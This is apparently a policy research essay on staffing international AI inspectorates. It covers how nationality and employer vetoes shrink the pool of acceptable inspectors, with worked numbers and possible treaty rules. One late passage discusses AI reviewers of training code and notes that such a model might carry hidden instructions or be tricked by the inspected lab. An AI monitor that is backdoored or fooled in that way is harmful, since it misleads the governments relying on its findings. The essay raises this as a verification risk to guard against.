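American labs trust many foreigners with secrets that an inspector might never see. The think tank MacroPolo reported in 2023 that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The figures include researchers at universities, and the country of someone's first degree is an imperfect guide to citizenship. Still, labs that refused everyone with a Chinese background would lose many of their best people.

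An employee may work on a model every day for years, whereas an inspector may visit for only a few days, under escort. A foreign intelligence service might therefore prefer to recruit an employee, which weakens the case for refusing inspectors by nationality.

The comparison with employees also has limits. A lab chooses its employees, can restrict their access and can dismiss or sue them. Many are permanent residents who want to stay in the country, and their shares lose value if a rival steals the company's work. An inspector might have immunity and no such stake. An inspector who visited several labs could also compare secrets that the companies hide from one another.

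The employment of foreign staff shows that a government can manage the risk some of them pose if it can check them and limit what they do, but this does not mean it could safely admit an inspector whom a rival government helped to choose.

### An example with 60 inspectors

Suppose an inspectorate has 60 inspectors: 24 from the United States and its allies (including 10 Americans), 12 from China and countries aligned with it (including 8 Chinese), and 24 from elsewhere. The United States and China each refuse everyone from the other's bloc. They also refuse their own citizens, as some states do for legal reasons.

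The United States then refuses 12 people from the Chinese bloc and 10 Americans, which leaves 38. China refuses 24 people from the American bloc and eight Chinese, which leaves 28. Only the 24 people from outside both blocs can work in both countries. If the two governments refused only their own and each other's citizens, 42 people could work in both.

| Invented case | Can enter US labs | Can enter Chinese labs | Can enter both |
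|---|---|---|---|
| Each side refuses the whole rival bloc and its own citizens | 38 | 28 | 24 |
| Each side refuses only the rival's citizens and its own | 42 | 42 | 42 |

For routine visits, an AI inspectorate could send different people to different countries, as the OPCW does. But it might want the same people to visit both sides, so that neither could complain of a harsher standard. If one of the two governments had accused the other, both would have to approve the team for a search under the MIRI draft, so the inspectorate would also need people acceptable to both.

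Twenty-four people are enough to count chips at a fair number of sites, but expertise is a tighter limit. If a quarter of them have worked at a frontier lab, only six have that experience. American nuclear power plants have two resident government inspectors each. At that rate, six people could cover three labs, with nobody to fill in during holidays or illness.

A quarter may be optimistic. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, mostly at American and Chinese firms. Citizens of other countries who have this technical experience probably gained it at one of those firms.

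### Former employers

An inspector's previous employer could therefore cause as much distrust as their nationality. Someone who left OpenAI last year may have friends there, own shares in it or hope to return. To Anthropic, the same person would be a competitor's former employee with access to its secrets, and a Chinese lab might see them as an agent of American industry.

Suppose four of the six experienced inspectors used to work for American labs and the other two for Chinese labs. If each government refused people who had worked for the other country's labs, the United States would accept four and China two. None of the six could work in both countries, even though they all came from neutral countries.

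The inspectorate could bar people from inspecting a former employer or its direct competitors for two years, and require them to sell their shares. But there are few frontier labs, so a ban on competitors might leave a new inspector with almost none to inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so an engineer who waited two years might also no longer understand the newest training methods.

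An inspector who hopes to work for an AI lab later also has a reason not to annoy it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the OPCW and IAEA at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also warn that the OPCW's seven-year limit on service drives experienced people away.

Paying 60 inspectors $1 million each would cost $60 million a year, not far below the OPCW's whole budget. Governments have spent much more on other security projects, but diplomats might not accept an organisation whose inspectors earn several times as much as its director. Temporary posts would be cheaper. The UK institute attracts people from industry for what tomsmilton calls a "tour of duty", but an inspectorate that did the same would have more inspectors who were thinking about their next job.

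### Data centres in another country

American and Chinese companies also use data centres abroad, where both the host government and the company's home government may want to decide which inspectors to admit. If the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for company sites applied to an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, only the Emirates would make that decision.

That would probably not satisfy the United States, since a model's weights are as valuable in Abu Dhabi as in Virginia. If the United States could also refuse inspectors in Abu Dhabi, 38 of the 60 in the example would remain, or 30 if the Emirates then refused eight of those. If the data centre rented chips to a Chinese lab and China also gained a veto, only 24 would remain, even if the Emirates refused no one.

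A treaty could give the right to refuse inspectors only to the country where the chips are. This would be simpler, but a company might then put its chips in a country known to refuse difficult inspectors. Alternatively, the treaty could let a foreign government with secrets at the site limit access to certain rooms or files, but not reject the whole team.

Governments would veto fewer inspectors if secret work were kept separate from ordinary work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A government has less reason to vet the inspectors at a commercial data centre if its military uses a different one.

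### Which rules could keep enough inspectors available?

The negotiators could limit refusals directly, or they could make states less eager to refuse.

| Rule | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require reasons | Discourages refusals made only for revenge | May expose secret intelligence |
| Cap the number of refusals | Protects the size of the pool | May force a state to admit a suspected spy |
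| Set a minimum for each speciality | Protects rare skills | Needs agreement on who counts as an expert |
| Allow no changes after notice | Prevents last-minute obstruction | Leaves no remedy if new evidence emerges |
| Send mixed teams | Makes findings more credible to both sides | Requires each side to admit a rival |
| Train experts from neutral countries | Enlarges the pool that both sides accept | Takes years and needs the labs' help |
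| Use checks that reveal less | Gives states less reason to refuse | Needs technology that both sides trust |

#### Reasons and caps

A state that had to give good reasons could no longer refuse a Dutch engineer just because it disliked Dutch export controls. But it could claim to have secret evidence against the engineer, and the inspectorate could not easily check this. A small panel could hear such evidence in private, if governments were willing to share it. The United States and China would probably not trust the same panel with their intelligence.

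A cap would be easier to enforce. If each state could refuse 15 of the 60 inspectors, not counting its own citizens, the United States could still refuse all 12 people from the Chinese bloc. China could refuse all 10 Americans and five of the 14 people from US allies, but it would have to accept the other nine. The number of inspectors acceptable to both would rise from 24 to 33.

With a cap of six, the United States could not even refuse all eight Chinese inspectors, so it might stay out of the agreement. But a high cap could let a state remove everyone with frontier-lab experience, since only 15 of the 60 inspectors would have it if the share were a quarter across the whole group.

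#### A minimum for each speciality

The treaty could deal with that directly by requiring each state to accept a minimum number of experienced inspectors, say eight of the 15. If experience were spread evenly, China's broad refusals would leave it with seven, so it would have to accept one more of its choice. That would be a much smaller concession for China than accepting Americans in general.

The specialities would be hard to define. The OPCW has known for decades what a munitions specialist does, but an AI inspectorate might need experts in a technique that did not exist when states signed the treaty. Negotiators could let the head of the inspectorate revise the list of specialities every year, though a state might suspect the head of changing it to impose a particular inspector.

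#### A freeze after notice

The OPCW's ban on refusing inspectors after notice of an inspection would matter at least as much for AI, because a lab could move data or stop a training run while officials argued about the team. But a lab's secrets can change quickly. A host might accept an inspector in January and discover in March that its newest model could break important codes. Unless the host could then restrict the inspector's access to that model, the rule would give it a reason to refuse almost everyone in January.

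#### Mixed teams

If a mixed team of one American, one Chinese and one Brazilian inspector agrees on a finding, neither the US nor the Chinese government can easily dismiss it. The American and Chinese inspectors can also watch each other. But each government would have to admit the inspectors it most wants to keep out, so mixed teams are better suited to counting chips than to reviewing code. On a more sensitive visit, the Brazilian could inspect the code while the other two checked only the equipment and the final result.

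#### Training people from neutral countries

Training could raise the number of experienced neutral inspectors from six to, say, 12 of the 24. Brazil, India or Kenya might want this training even without inspections, because their engineers would gain rare skills. But a useful course would need realistic training code and a large group of chips. If the trainees learned at an American lab, China might treat them as former American employees. A school with openly released models and its own data centre would avoid that problem, although its graduates would know less about the labs' newest methods.

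#### Checks that reveal less

States might accept more inspectors if each inspector learned less. An inspector can check a monitoring device for tampering without seeing what the chips are computing. According to Scher and Thiergart, limiting the data that can flow between groups of chips could prevent large training runs while still letting the chips run models that answer users' questions. Inspectors would need physical access to verify this, but they wouldn't need to see the code.

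More ambitious systems would check the code automatically. Scher suggests an AI reviewer that reports only possible violations to the human inspectors. Baker and colleagues point out that operators could wipe confidential information from an AI auditor's memory afterwards. They also discuss giving human auditors only a yes-or-no result, or physically isolating volunteers who need to see more.

An AI reviewer would raise the nationality problem again, because China and the United States would be unlikely to trust each other's models to read their training code. A model might contain hidden instructions, or the lab under inspection might trick it. Both governments would need to examine the model, the engineers who built it and the machine it ran on.

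One possible machine is a data centre that both sides have checked, which Harack and colleagues propose using for calculations that confirm a claim without revealing the data behind it. They think states could verify rules on work in data centres after about five years of serious effort, but not today. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing state or company secrets.

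Until then, states would depend more on people. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready for use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The staffing problem would therefore be worst under an early agreement, before the tools that might reduce it were ready.

### The case for an unrestricted right to refuse

The best argument for letting states refuse any inspector is that they might not join an agreement otherwise. An AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out many of the most important labs, and both governments know this. If either insisted on an unlimited right to refuse, the other states would have to choose between a smaller pool of inspectors and no inspections in that country. In the example, even broad refusals leave 24 inspectors who can work on both sides.

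The right to refuse inspectors also lets a government act on secret intelligence without exposing its source. If a government had to accept an inspector it distrusted, it could obstruct the visit in other ways, such as delaying the visa or hiding more of the site, so a quiet refusal might do less damage.

These arguments are strong for refusing individual inspectors, and fairly strong for refusing citizens of a rival power. They are weaker for refusals that exclude a whole speciality. Other states will give up some of their freedom to develop AI only if they believe the inspectors could catch cheating, and they would have little confidence in inspectors who can count chips but cannot read training code. A state could keep the right to reject any particular expert without giving a reason, as long as it accepted enough others who could do the same job.
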